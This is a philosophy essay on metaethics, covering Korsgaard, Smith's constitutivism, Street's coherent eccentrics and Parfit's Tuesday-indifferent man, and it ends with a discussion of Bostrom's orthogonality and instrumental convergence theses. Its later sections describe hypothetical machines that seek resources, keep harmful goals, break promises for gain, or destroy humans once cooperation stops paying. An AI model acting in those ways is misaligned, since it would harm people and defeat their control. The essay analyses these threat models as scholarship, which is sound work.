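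One objection is that Clara couldn't value anything without oxygen either, yet she need not value oxygen for its own sake. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, a later paper, Korsgaard says she no longer needs the general principle that whatever makes all value possible must itself be valuable. She now says that to value people is to confer value on the things they choose or care about. If Clara treats her own choices as worth pursuing, she already values herself in this sense. The objection no longer applies, because oxygen makes no choices.

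Critics most often dispute the next step, from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's. If Clara matters because she is human, other people matter too. But she might treat her choices as worth pursuing because they are hers. She could then accept that Ben must value his own humanity and still see no reason to help him.

Korsgaard takes up this problem in the section "Obligating one another" of *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she argues that reasons are public by nature, much as the meanings of words are. If a man you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you understand that he is giving you a reason to stop, and you cannot hear his words as mere noise. This describes well how most people respond. But a person can understand someone else's reason without sharing it. For example, a chess player knows why her opponent wants to take her queen,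 but that gives her no reason to let him.

### Smith's ranking of agents

Smith likes Kant's conclusion but says he does not understand Kant's argument for it well enough to assess it. His own argument begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing set their own standard for what counts as a good member. A good parasite, for example, is good at living off its host, however bad this is for the host. Ryan Davis (2016) notes that Smith also takes the examples of toasters and burglars from Thomson. We can call someone a good burglar without approving of burglary, so Smith has not yet made a moral assumption. Thomson's idea is old, and *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology.

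Smith thinks agents are one such kind. An agent is anything whose behaviour we can explain by what it wants and what it believes about how to get it, so magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects count. Sharks have no normative reasons, because they cannot grasp that they might deserve criticism for ignoring one. Among agents that do have normative reasons, the best are those that robustly do what they have most reason to do. If two doctors prescribe the right drug, but only one would have noticed if the patient had been allergic to it, that doctor's success is more robust.

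Each theory of reasons has its own conception of an ideal agent. Other things being equal, Smith prefers a theory that explains as much as its rival while assuming less, and one whose ideal agents act on their reasons more robustly.

Smith applies this test to the Humean theory, on which an ideal agent knows how to achieve his ends and has coherent, suitably general desires, whatever they are for. He adds self-control, because it makes an agent more reliable. For example, an agent tempted by a chocolate might pinch himself, and the pain might restore his desire for the apple, which he has more reason to eat.

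Self-control does not remove conflicts between a person's desires at different times. Suppose Dana, at thirty, wants all her money to go to strangers and puts it permanently out of her reach. At fifty, she wants to use it to help her brother. If both desires are as informed and coherent as the Humean requires, then doing what she had most reason to do at thirty prevents her from doing what she has most reason to do at fifty. The same can happen between people, as when Ann builds her dam and floods the valley Ben wanted to save.

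A Humean can imagine an ideal agent who avoids these conflicts because his desires happen to fit his later desires and everyone else's. Or the agent might be strong enough to dominate other people, or live where they cannot reach him. But Smith objects that such an agent's success is fragile, since it would end if the agent's circumstances were slightly different.

Smith's solution is to give the ideal agent two intrinsic desires. The first is that all agents have the capacities to learn how to get what they want and to get it, which Smith calls wanting everyone to be helped. The second is not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, as long as that use does not interfere with someone else's. Smith holds that an agent who lacks either desire is open to rational criticism. A Humean must deny this.

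Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If Ben loses his desire not to interfere with Ann, he can still recognise that he has most reason to leave her alone, and use his self-control to do so. Ann's success no longer depends on whether Ben happens to want to leave her alone. Dana can restrain herself in the same way at thirty when she is tempted to limit her own later choices. Smith concludes that his ideal agents are more robust than the Humean's, and that his theory assumes no more than the Humean's about what the world contains.

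### A narrower agreement

Smith's 1994 view required all possible rational agents to want the same things for the same circumstances. His current view requires only that all ideal agents share a desire to help and a desire not to interfere. Their other desires can differ, so one may become a monk and another a playboy.

The two shared desires still leave a lot unsettled. If Ann's dam would power a hospital, helping people might mean flooding Ben's valley, and Smith admits that his argument gives only vague guidance on weighing such reasons. He expects people to settle some of these questions by agreeing on social rules. Philosophers like Shinger and Shcanlon might make progress on others if they start from the reasons to help and not to interfere instead of their own moral convictions.

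The new claim also assumes less about what reasoning can do. Smith's ideal agents share the two desires because nobody who lacked them would count as ideal, not because good reasoning would lead everyone to them. Hubin's malicious agent might make his desires fully coherent without acquiring either one. Smith can say that this man falls short as an agent, but not that more thought would change his mind. Smith still thinks it is "not absurd to hope" that people will one day act as ideal agents do.

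The agreement among ideal agents follows from how Smith defines them, but it is not trivial if his standard really comes from the nature of agency. In his earlier paper *The Magic of Constitutivism*, Smith quotes Eric Wiland's suspicion that getting reasons out of agency is like pulling rabbits out of hats, and that there must be a trick.

### Why an agent should be robust

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, suspects that Smith's argument goes wrong partly in its demand for robustness. A good missile does not preserve itself, since it has to blow up when it reaches its target, and it is unclear why a good agent should have to preserve itself either.

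Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*, defends Smith against this objection, though she is not convinced that his project succeeds. She points out that the missile's guidance system must last at least until it has done its job, and argues that an agent's job is never done. She thinks realising one's intrinsic desires is like spending time with friends, which has no built-in end, unlike telling a joke, which ends with the punchline. People want to be good neighbours and to look after their families, for example, and they do not expect to finish doing either.

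That is true of many human desires, but Smith's agents can want almost anything. Suppose a sculptor wants only to finish one statue and does not care what happens to her afterwards. Lindeman can say that the function of agency is to realise whatever desires the sculptor has, including any she acquires later. But it is hard to see why she is a worse agent for using all her strength on the one thing she wants.

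Robustness also seems to favour undemanding theories. If people had reason only to try to get what they want, ideal agents would rarely fail to do what they had reason to do. Smith could reply that such a theory explains less than its rivals. But that depends on what a theory of reasons has to explain, and a Humean may not agree that it has to explain why everyone has reason to help strangers.

Bukoski also accuses Smith of using "ideal agent" in two senses: an agent that is excellent of its kind, as a toaster can be, and the fully rational self from his 1994 theory of reasons. Lindeman replies that the rational self needs full information so that it does not rely on luck to desire the right things. Lindeman argues that a self willing to ruin its own judgment for pleasure would also be relying on luck, so the rational self needs a desire to protect its capacities too. This reply is ingenious,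 but on Smith's theory what is desirable depends on what the rational self desires, so it is unclear what that self would be lucky to get right.

### From a later self to strangers

Even if an ideal agent must protect her own future capacities, she might not care about anyone else's. Dana at thirty is the same person as Dana at fifty but not the same person as a stranger, and Bukoski thinks Smith has given no good reason to treat this difference as irrelevant.

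Lindeman thinks Smith can do without that assumption, because people depend on others much as they depend on their own past selves. A stranger whose education Dana could support might one day be the only doctor able to save her life. This is very unlikely for any particular stranger, but Lindeman takes robustness to require that an ideal agent have anything she might possibly need to remain ideal, as far as she can control this. Since Dana might come to depend on anyone, she has to care about everyone's capacities.

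Dana could instead want only her own capacities protected, and help strangers only when doing so would protect those capacities. Lindeman answers that even a fully informed agent would not know the future, so Dana might not know whose help she will need. But Smith's ideal agents know everything about how to achieve their ends, and it is hard to see how Dana could know that without knowing whose help she will need. Lindeman also admits in a note that someone we help may later use his capacities to hinder us, and that Smith has to explain why helping him would not then count as undermining ourselves. If we have a reason to help a stranger merely because we might need him, we also seem to have a reason not to help him, since he might hinder us.

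The argument would be incomplete even if caring about strangers always benefited the agent. It would show that an intrinsic desire for their good is useful, but a desire can be useful without its object being worth wanting, as Howard's case of the demon and the mud suggests.

These problems are worst for a tyrant strong enough to dominate everyone else. Smith rejects Gilbert Harman's theory of morality partly because it implies that powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate have no moral obligations to the rest of us, so his own argument needs to apply to such people. Smith can say that the tyrant's success is fragile, because other people would stop him if he were weaker. That is true of every human tyrant so far, but we can imagine one so secure that he would be weaker only if the world were very different.

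The desire not to interfere also protects other people from the tyrant. His own protection would come from their desire not to interfere with him, and he could benefit from that without sharing it. Agents may act on their reasons most robustly in a world where everyone has Smith's two desires, but it does not follow that each agent would become more robust by acquiring them. Smith can answer that he is describing an ideal agent, not advising the tyrant on how to protect himself. But then we need a further reason to judge agents by how they would do in a world of ideal agents instead of in their own.

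Smith claims only to have shown that his conception of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one. He postpones arguing that it is the best conception available, but assumes that it is when he draws his conclusions about morality.

### Why care about being an agent?

A burglar who keeps leaving the jewels behind out of pity is a bad burglar, but few of us think he should become a better one. Similarly, the tyrant might accept every step of Smith's argument, agree that he is a bad agent, and still not think he should become a better one.

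Enoch raised a general objection to constitutivism in 2006. As Ferrero presents it, Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If we tell the shmagent that nobody can be an agent without that aim, he replies that he is happy being a shmagent. Someone who doesn't care about chess can ignore its rules, and Enoch thinks the norms of agency similarly bind only those who have a reason to be agents. He argues that the nature of agency cannot provide that reason, so constitutivism cannot explain all our reasons.

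Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, all other activities fall under it, since people who take up chess or give it up on purpose are already acting. Second, people exercise agency even when they question it. A player can stop playing chess and consider whether it is worth playing, but anyone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore already an agent. People can stop being agents by falling asleep, or even by killing themselves, but someone who decides to do this for a reason exercises agency in carrying out the decision.

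This is a strong reply to someone who claims to stand outside agency altogether. But Ferrero shows only that the capacity to act on reasons and discuss them with others is inescapable. The tyrant has that capacity and may use it very well. He is asking why he should be an ideal agent, and that question remains open even if he cannot avoid being an agent of some sort. Constitutivists can make it easier to derive concern for other people by including more in agency, but this also makes it easier for the tyrant to do without some of it. Ferrero does not try to derive any particular norms from agency.

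Other defenders of constitutivism don't rely on inescapability. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and have therefore overestimated Enoch's objection. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no further reason to be an agent. Lindeman similarly says that Smith only has to explain why everyone has certain reasons, not show that everyone must care about the function of agency. This seems fair, since a person can have a reason and be unmoved by it.

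In *Constitutivism on Rabbits Hats and Holy Grails*, Enoch objects to Smith's version. Lindeman quotes his complaint that anyone who wonders why we should care about the function of agency should not be happy with the answer "because this is what 'reason' means". She does not see why Smith's answer is merely about words. It is more than that if his theory of reasons is correct on independent grounds. But the tyrant who doubts that theory will not find support for it in the fact that he is an agent.

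### Street on form and content

*Constructivism in Metaethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) describes constructivism as the view that any normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. Like Korsgaard, Sharon Street is a constructivist who thinks that reasons come from the point of view of agents who value things. Korsgaard thinks that every agent's point of view leads to morality, but Street thinks that what people have reason to do depends on what they in particular value.

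Street does accept some requirements that apply to all agents. Suppose Ben says that he has most reason to save the valley and knows that he can save it only by speaking at a public hearing, but insists that he has no reason to speak. Unless he has failed to put these thoughts together, we would doubt that he really thinks he has reason to save the valley. For Street, part of thinking that one has a reason to do something is recognising a reason to take the necessary means.

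This requirement is formal because it applies equally to people who want to build dams and people who want to save valleys, without supplying either goal. Ben can still be wrong about his reasons, since he may not have noticed what his own values imply. But the requirement does not commit him to valuing humanity or helping strangers unless something else he values does.

A Kantian might reply that if all agents must take the means to their ends, as Street concedes, then at least one norm does not depend on what they value, and there may be others. But each further norm needs its own argument. Someone who ignored the requirement about means would hardly count as having ends at all, while the tyrant has ends and pursues them efficiently. Street supports her view with imagined agents who are coherent but value things that no human does. If she is right, the tyrant has a reason to spare other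 people only if something he already values gives him one.

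## Coherent agents whose values no human shares

Street calls these agents ideally coherent eccentrics. They know all the non-evaluative facts and their attitudes fit together, but what they value strikes almost everyone else as pointless or horrible. Philosophers usually invent them as counterexamples to the view that people's reasons depend on what they would want if they were informed and consistent. On that view, an informed and consistent man who wanted only to torture others would have reason to torture them. Street accepts that her theory has consequences like this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and argues that they are easier to believe than they first seem.

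### From Hume's finger to Parfit's Tuesdays

Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. This illustrates his claim that reason can fault a preference only when it involves a mistaken belief. He adds that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, so he is not saying that reason favours selfishness. But a man who wants to protect his finger would normally also want to survive, and the end of the world would kill him, so to make him coherent we have to suppose that he cares about avoiding scratches and hardly anything else.

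Rawls imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says that we would first look for some other explanation, such as that the man fears people and counts grass to avoid them. But if he really is like this and nothing can change him, Rawls accepts what his own definition of a person's good implies, which is that this man's good consists mainly in counting grass. Since the man does no harm, the case tests a theory of what is good for a person and leaves morality aside.

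Gibbard's coherent Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, and he pursues this aim without confusion or inner conflict. Gibbard introduced him in 1999, in a discussion of Korsgaard, to challenge the idea that consistency is enough to make someone moral. Hubin uses a malicious agent for much the same purpose in the dispute with Smith.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) quotes a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays that would explain this. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational even though the man has all his facts right.

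Williams could call Caligula cruel without claiming that he has reasoned badly. That reply doesn't work for the man who is indifferent to his own pain on future Tuesdays, because he hurts only himself. If anything is wrong with his preference, it has to be something like irrationality, so his case is a clearer test of Hume's view than Caligula's.

### Filling in the man's Tuesdays

According to Parfit, the man cares about his pain in the normal way during a Tuesday. Taken literally, this means his preferences change at midnight. Suppose he has booked a mildly painful operation for Wednesday, and his clinic charges £10 to change an appointment. On Monday he pays to swap it for an agonising operation on Tuesday. Just after midnight, he starts to care about the agony due that day and pays to swap back. He now has his original booking and is £20 poorer.

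Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street considers this reading and describes the man's earlier and later selves as at war. On Monday he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week. This makes him a poor example of a coherent eccentric and raises the question of whether the Monday self is wronging the Tuesday one.

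A comment on LessWrong, under *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, suggests that the man violates expected utility theory because he forgets to add in the Tuesdays. But the theory lets people's utilities differ, and he gives Tuesday's pain no weight rather than forgetting it. The commenter also observes, more persuasively, that the man may never see any point in reforming himself. From Wednesday to Monday, caring about Tuesdays would only lead him to accept more pain on days he already cares about. On Tuesday he does care about that day's pain, but it is too late to change his earlier choices, and he doesn't care about the next Tuesday because it is in the future. If he got tired of paying the clinic, he might want to end the conflict. But on Monday the obvious way to do that would be to stop minding pain on Tuesdays when they arrived, so pressure towards coherence could make him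 more eccentric.

Street calls her second version of the man Indy, and he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. She supposes that he goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. He stays calm and does not really suffer in the ordinary way. Street argues that when we picture his life in this detail, he seems strange but no longer so obviously irrational, and it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

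Chappell replies that Street has made Indy reasonable by removing what was peculiar about him. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and lost track of the days, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and conclude that it was Tuesday. His indifference is therefore a response to a change in how pain feels to him, not to the date. He has the ordinary preference for having pain when it will not make him suffer, like someone who asks a dentist to wait for the anaesthetic.

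Chappell therefore proposes a third version, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. To test whether someone is really like this, Chappell offers him two options:

1. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by first convincing him that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

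Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays picks the first option, but if Indy picks it, he no longer looks reasonable. If he picks the second, he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along, and his detachment had merely kept the matter from coming up.

This is a good objection to using Indy's calm to defend every version of the man, but it doesn't show what mistake the man who picks the first option makes. Chappell says that his choice seems as irrational as ever, which appeals to an intuition most readers will share. A follower of Hume can answer that we find the choice irrational because we mind agony so much that we can barely imagine not minding it in advance. Chappell's version also departs from Parfit's description, in which the man does care about his pain on the day. In Parfit's original case, which needs no machine or false belief about the date, the man knows today that he will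 suffer horribly tomorrow and doesn't yet care.

### Agony and reasons

Parfit explains the man's mistake by appealing to object-given reasons, which come from the nature of the thing that someone might want or want to avoid. What agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, and agony feels the same on Tuesdays as on other days. The man can therefore be procedurally rational and still fail to respond to this reason. Parfit calls this a failure of substantive rationality. He also predicts wide agreement about such matters under ideal conditions.

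Parfit expects some subjectivists to say that they too can conclude that everyone has reason to want to avoid all future agony. They might argue that everyone has reason to want what any fully rational person would want, and that any fully rational person would want to avoid all future agony. In passages from *On What Matters* (2011) that Smith quotes in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Parfit objects that the second claim is ambiguous. If "rational" means substantively rational, the claim is true, but subjectivists cannot use it because they deny that there are object-given reasons. If it means procedurally rational, they are not entitled to assume the claim. Parfit allows a possible exception for the few desires that anyone must have to be an agent at all.

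Parfit's dispute with the philosopher Richard Hare shows what Parfit means by saying that agony matters. In *Normativity*, Parfit retells Hare's story of a young Swiss guest who read Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and they agreed that people use it to express concern, so one can always ask whose concern it is. The guest was concerned about several things, and he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit thinks Hare did not understand one use of "matters". Hare never tried to remind his guest that some things, such as suffering, really do matter.

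If Hare is right, when we tell the man on Monday that his agony matters, we express our concern about it, but he has overlooked nothing. Parfit thinks he has overlooked a truth. In *Responses*, Parfit goes further and claims that if there were no irreducibly normative facts, nothing would matter, because nobody would have any reason to care about anything. He compares these facts to mathematical facts, which people do not discover by observation and which, in his view, do not require strange objects to exist.

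The comparison with mathematics may reassure people who worry about what such facts could be. It helps less with the man himself, since a mathematician can usually offer a doubter a proof. Parfit doubts that anyone can define a reason in other terms, so he would convey the concept by getting people to think thoughts that use it, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. The man's case puts that thought in question, so the explanation will not help much if someone doubts it.

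Smith thinks Parfit is wrong to treat reasons as indefinable. It seems we can explain reasons for belief, at least, because they are roughly evidence that the belief is true. If reasons for desire were of a wholly different kind, the concept of a reason would be a "ragbag", like the concept of being a number or a dog. Smith follows Thomson in looking for a single account. Trust is correct when the person trusted is trustworthy, and a reason to trust her is evidence that she is. Similarly, a desire is correct when its object is desirable, and a reason for the desire is evidence that the object is desirable.

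Thomson's account needs an explanation of "desirable", and Smith argues that Parfit cannot supply one. Parfit explains goodness in terms of reasons to want things. If a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable, and being desirable is a matter of there being reasons to want it, the explanation is circular. Smith prefers his own earlier proposal that the desirable is what we would desire if we were fully informed and rational. He thinks this explains why a desire for something undesirable is incorrect, since we would not have that desire if we were fully informed and rational. Parfit can reply that the circle arises only if we accept Thomson's account, which he does not need to do.

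Smith's other criticism, which concerns agony, is that Parfit overlooks the difference between what subjectivists assume and what they might derive. Smith starts from two capacities, believing for good reasons and realising one's desires. These can conflict, as when a man wants something so badly that he talks himself into believing he has it. Smith argues that only someone who desires to help and not to interfere can have both capacities without any conflict. Agony undermines both, so anyone fully rational would want to avoid it on any day, including Tuesdays. The man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays would then be irrational even without object-given reasons.

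Unlike Parfit, Smith gives the man an argument. But the argument depends on the desires that Bukoski and others doubt Smith can derive, and it gives an odd account of what is wrong with agony. Suppose a drug will leave the man too confused on Tuesday to reason or pursue anything, but fully able to suffer. Agony would then not take away any capacity he would otherwise have used that day, so Smith's argument gives him no obvious reason to mind it. Most of us would think that how agony feels is reason enough.

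### What an eccentric could still learn

Whether the eccentrics would come to agree with us depends a good deal on which facts we give them. If we give them only non-evaluative facts, it is hard to find any that they lack. Parfit's man remembers what last Tuesday was like. The grass counter can know how much other people enjoy friendship and how dull they find lawns. John Newton changed partly because he came to imagine his captives' terror, but Caligula may imagine his victims' terror just as vividly and enjoy it. So we have no reason to expect non-evaluative information to make the eccentrics agree with us.

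We could add facts about value to the list, such as the fact that agony is equally bad whatever the day. Every fully informed person would then believe it. But we would have produced this agreement by choosing what counts as information and by assuming that such facts exist, which subjectivists deny. An account of value based on informed wishes would also become circular.

A realist might respond by giving the eccentrics only the non-evaluative facts and predicting that good reasoning would lead them to the evaluative ones, as it leads people to theorems. This assumes less at the start, but the eccentrics are the cases that make the prediction doubtful. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies the idea to artificial agents, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values. It claims no more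 than that because what the truths are, and how either would discover them, remain open questions. It also notes that such a machine would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. That conclusion is about a machine that is already a genuine moral agent, though, and a mechanical version of the grass counter might not be one.

An exploratory LessWrong post, *Value Convergence Through Rational Inquiry*, imagines a superintelligence that arrived in the 1800s and permitted slavery without question. If that would have been a failure, then matching the values of the day is not enough. The post suggests that some goals refer to a property the agent has yet to discover. Two agents who both wanted to do whatever is just, but didn't claim to know what that is, might start with different opinions and come to agree through inquiry. This seems right if there is something to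 discover, but they would agree partly because they shared that goal from the start. The grass counter's goal refers only to lawns, so inquiry would only make him better at counting.

### Knowing what is good and not caring

Even if Caligula learned that cruelty is bad, in whatever sense the realist has in mind, he might carry on being cruel. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would know the moral facts, that nobody can know them without having some motive to act on them, and that such an agent would therefore act morally. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's work that draws on a review by John Danaher, calls this the motivating belief objection. Hume would reject the second step, since he thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone.

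The objection is to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom imagines machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

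Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom gives three reasons why it does not depend on Hume:

1. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them.
2. An agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. It might be possible to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

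The first reason is enough to answer the objection in Caligula's case. Knowing that cruelty is bad may bother him slightly, but his love of cruelty may be far stronger. Defenders of the objection would have to claim that moral knowledge always outweighs other motives, which is not true even of people who want to be good.

The second reason depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He uses Parfit's man as an illustration without taking a side on whether the man is irrational. The man could still be very good at planning his appointments. Similarly, if full rationality includes some faculty for grasping moral facts, an agent could lack that faculty and still plan very well. This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but also less of a threat to Parfit. Someone who believes that all fully rational agents would care about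 agony can accept the thesis and add that some very intelligent agents would not be fully rational.

In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung also rejects the argument from moral facts and motivating judgments, and gives a reason to expect bad goals to last. If a player wants his football team to win, losing that desire would be bad for the goal, since he might then join the other side. Giving up almost any goal is a mistake by that goal's own standard. Dung therefore predicts that a superintelligent system with goals bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgment.

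In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining an alien who pays us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The example is good evidence that planning skill does not depend on how worthwhile the goal is. But the people in it want the money, so it does not show that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake. For that, we have to rely on the absence of any obvious obstacle. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a stronger thesis, that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself.

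### Possible minds and likely ones

An agent can be possible without being likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a well-known defence of the orthogonality thesis addresses only the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. Someone can reject that view and still think that intelligent agents tend to have some goals much more often than others. Humans, for example, are intelligent, and hardly any of them count grass for work or pleasure.

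*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis as the claim that a system's skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee that it cares about human welfare, the objective moral good or anything else in particular. It draws the suitably cautious conclusion that, before using such a system, we should not be extremely confident that its goals are harmless. This is much weaker than predicting that the system will pursue a goal such as making paperclips.

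According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the separation of intelligence from values is merely an assumption of classical decision theory, which treats what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. In living things, the two evolved together because both help organisms survive and grow, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reasonable warning against treating a feature of a formula as a discovery about minds. Bostrom partly agrees, since he expects an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and perhaps its offspring. But the fact that knowledge and values evolved together in animals does not prove that nobody could build a mind in which they developed separately. And an agent whose values all served its own survival might care no more about others than Caligula does.

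*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that a superintelligent agent would have a primitive understanding of morality or of what people tell it to do. It cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on language models, which show a good deal of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. This is evidence against the idea that a highly intelligent machine would take a careless instruction literally. It also suggests that Bostrom's second reason may not describe the systems people build, because they do pick up moral beliefs, or something close to them. His first reason remains, because an agent can understand what someone wants without being moved to act on it, as a torturer can understand what his victim is begging for and carry on.

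### Wanting the same means

Bostrom does expect intelligent agents to agree about some things. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue survival, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. The grass counter, for example, wants his fee because he needs to eat to keep counting.

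Agents can agree about means in this way and still disagree completely about ends. A machine that calculates pi and a machine that makes paperclips may both want all the metal and energy they can get. Like Ann and Ben, who each want the larger slice of cake, they want the same kind of thing for themselves and so may fight over it. Bostrom thinks a modest goal may not do much to limit a machine's use of resources. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't set back anything else it cares about.

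Other philosophers have drawn more optimistic conclusions from similar premises. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, compares Bostrom's argument with one by Kant, on which everyone has a reason to want a world where people sometimes help each other, because any limited agent will sometimes need help. Rawls argues similarly that everyone has reason to want certain basic goods, whatever their plan of life. Kant's argument is about agents weak enough to need one another, but Bostrom worries about an agent powerful enough not to need anyone else. He points out that a machine might cooperate with humans while this helped it calculate pi, but stop once it expected to get more decimals by destroying them.

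Sharadin also questions whether the agreement about means would be as wide as Bostrom thinks. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom needs the acquisition of enormous resources to be rather like a magic button that fulfils one goal of anyone who presses it, which every agent would have a reason to press. Sharadin argues that this does not follow on either of the main accounts of what promoting a goal is, one of which says that it is making the goal more likely to be achieved. If he is right, intelligent agents with strange values may not even have frightening means in common. However, Bostrom's claim is only about a wide range of goals and situations, so a few exceptions would not refute it.

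### Changing one's goals to suit others

Dung's football player has a reason to keep his goal, but there are exceptions. Bostrom mentions agents who change their goals so that others will trust them, or because others want them to have particular goals. An agent may also want different goals, such as more compassionate ones, or may drop part of a complicated goal because it takes too much memory to store.

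*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the point about trust with a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to a machine, and the machine promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose the machine wants only paperclips. It gets 10 if Alice is nice and 2 if she is mean, and rewarding her would use up 3. Once she has been nice, the machine ends up with 7 if it keeps its promise and 10 if it breaks it, so it will break it. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves the machine with 2.

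Now suppose that the machine first changes its own goals, in a way that Alice can check, so that it counts breaking a promise as a loss of 5 paperclips. Breaking the promise is then worth only 5 to the machine, while keeping it is still worth 7. The machine will keep its promise, so Alice is nice. By the standard of its old goal, the machine has 7 paperclips instead of 2, so it had a good reason to give that goal up. It now cares about keeping promises for their own sake.

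Miller and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how many rivals an agent has and how strong they are. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goals. One with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. Where many agents compete and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, they might all end up with nearly the same goals, those best suited to bargaining, making threats and resisting them. In the story that opens the paper, a machine starts out wanting only paperclips, but they end up as a small part of what it cares about.

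They present this as a counterexample only to a strong version of orthogonality, which says that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Their argument does not refute a weak version, which says that for almost any such pair there is some environment where the two can be combined. Bostrom's own wording, that the combinations are possible in principle, seems closer to the weak version.

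This would be convergence on ends as well as means, since the agents would come to want the same things for their own sake. But they would change because of what others would do to them, not because they had discovered what is worth wanting. If the surviving goals included a taste for revenge, the agents would converge on that too. A Caligula might have to change his values if he had powerful neighbours, but could keep them if he had none.

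Most of these arguments assume an agent that knows exactly what its final goals are, since only then can it tell whether a change would serve them. Bostrom suggests that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know precisely what they want. His example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't particularly like children now. What she learns and experiences will help settle what she cares about. Parfit's man and Caligula already have fully settled values, so their cases may be less useful for understanding how informed human beings would change than for understanding what reason alone can require.

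## What agreement or disagreement among the informed would show

Caligula and the man who ignores his future Tuesdays are imaginary. Parfit worried more about real people who disagreed with him, especially gifted philosophers who had thought hard about the same arguments. In *On What Matters*, he responds with a prediction that he calls the Convergence Claim. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, quotes it in full. It says that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all met four conditions:

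1. They knew all the relevant non-normative facts.
2. They used the same normative concepts.
3. They understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
4. No distorting influence affected them.

Parfit sometimes says that "nearly all" of us would agree, which allows for a few mistakes even in ideal conditions. His claim is about beliefs, not desires, so a Caligula who knew that cruelty is bad and still enjoyed it would not be a counterexample.

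Parfit thinks much depends on this prediction because of how he thinks we know normative truths. *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* (2013), a seminar handout on his chapter about agreement, explains that he thinks we can't learn these truths through perception, empirical evidence or the meanings of words. We have to recognise them by reflecting on what seems plausible, which he calls intuition. But if other people reflected equally well in ideal conditions and found the opposite plausible, it would be hard to trust our own intuitions. "How could we be so special?" Parfit asks. If nobody could recognise such truths, he thinks, we could not rationally believe that there are any.

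Baumann's *In Search of the Trinity* (2021) traces this worry to Parfit's view of epistemic peers, who have the same evidence as we do, are as reliable in other cases, and are no more likely to have been misled. Parfit holds that we cannot rationally keep a belief if our peers disagree with it and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right. On a milder view, we should only become less confident. Parfit also believes that nothing would matter if there were no irreducibly normative truths, a claim that even many opponents of moral realism deny. Someone who rejects either of Parfit's views can take disagreement seriously without finding it so alarming.

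### Explaining disagreement away

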